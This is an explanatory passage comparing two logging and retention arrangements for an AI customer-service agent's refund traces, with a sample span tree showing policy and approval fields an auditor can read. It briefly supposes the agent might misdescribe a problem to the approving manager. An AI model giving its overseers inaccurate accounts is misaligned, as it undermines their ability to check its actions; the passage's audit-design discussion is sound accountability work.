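In the first arrangement, the shop records traces to help engineers find faults. Content capture is on, every engineer can read the captured text, and the telemetry store deletes everything after 30 days. The manager approved the refund by e-mail, so the trace doesn't include the approval.

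In the second, the shop keeps the text in a separate store for six months, and only the complaints team can read it. It keeps the spans for two years, along with a few fields about each refund and its approval. An auditor can read those fields, and the agent can't change them.

| Part of the record | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Spans, with names and times | Deleted in December | Engineers and the auditor can read them |
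| Customer's messages and the agent's replies | Deleted in December | Deleted in May |
| Amount, order and version of the rule | Deleted in December, if recorded at all | The auditor can read them |
| Approval | Possibly in the manager's e-mail | The auditor can read it |
| Model supplier's copy | None | None |
| Payment record | The payment company may provide it on request | The payment company may provide it on request |

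Nothing remains of the trace in the first arrangement. In the second, the accountant can ask the auditor for this:

```
invoke_agent customer-service       version 1.4.0
├── chat                            model-a-2026-10-01
├── execute_tool look_up_order
├── chat                            model-a-2026-10-01
├── execute_tool issue_refund       14:02:00
│     refund.order_id               5512
│     refund.amount                 80.00
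│     policy.id                     AR-REFUND-OVER-50
│     policy.version                3
│     approval.id                   ap-901
│     approval.approver_id          manager-14
│     approval.order_id             5512
│     approval.max_amount           80.00
│     approval.decided_at           14:01:20
└── chat                            model-a-2026-10-01
[instructions, messages and tool results deleted]
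```

This shows that the refund met the 50-dollar rule, but not why the customer wanted the money back or whether the agent described the problem to the manager accurately. If someone had disputed the refund before May, the shop could have exempted that one conversation from deletion until the dispute was over.

The first arrangement is worse for both privacy and accountability. For a month, every engineer could read the customer's complaint and address, and after that nobody could use the trace to check the refund. If the agent were high-risk and the new duties already applied, deleting its logs after 30 days would also break the six-month minimum. The second arrangement would meet that minimum, although a regulator could still decide that the agent's purpose required keeping the text longer.
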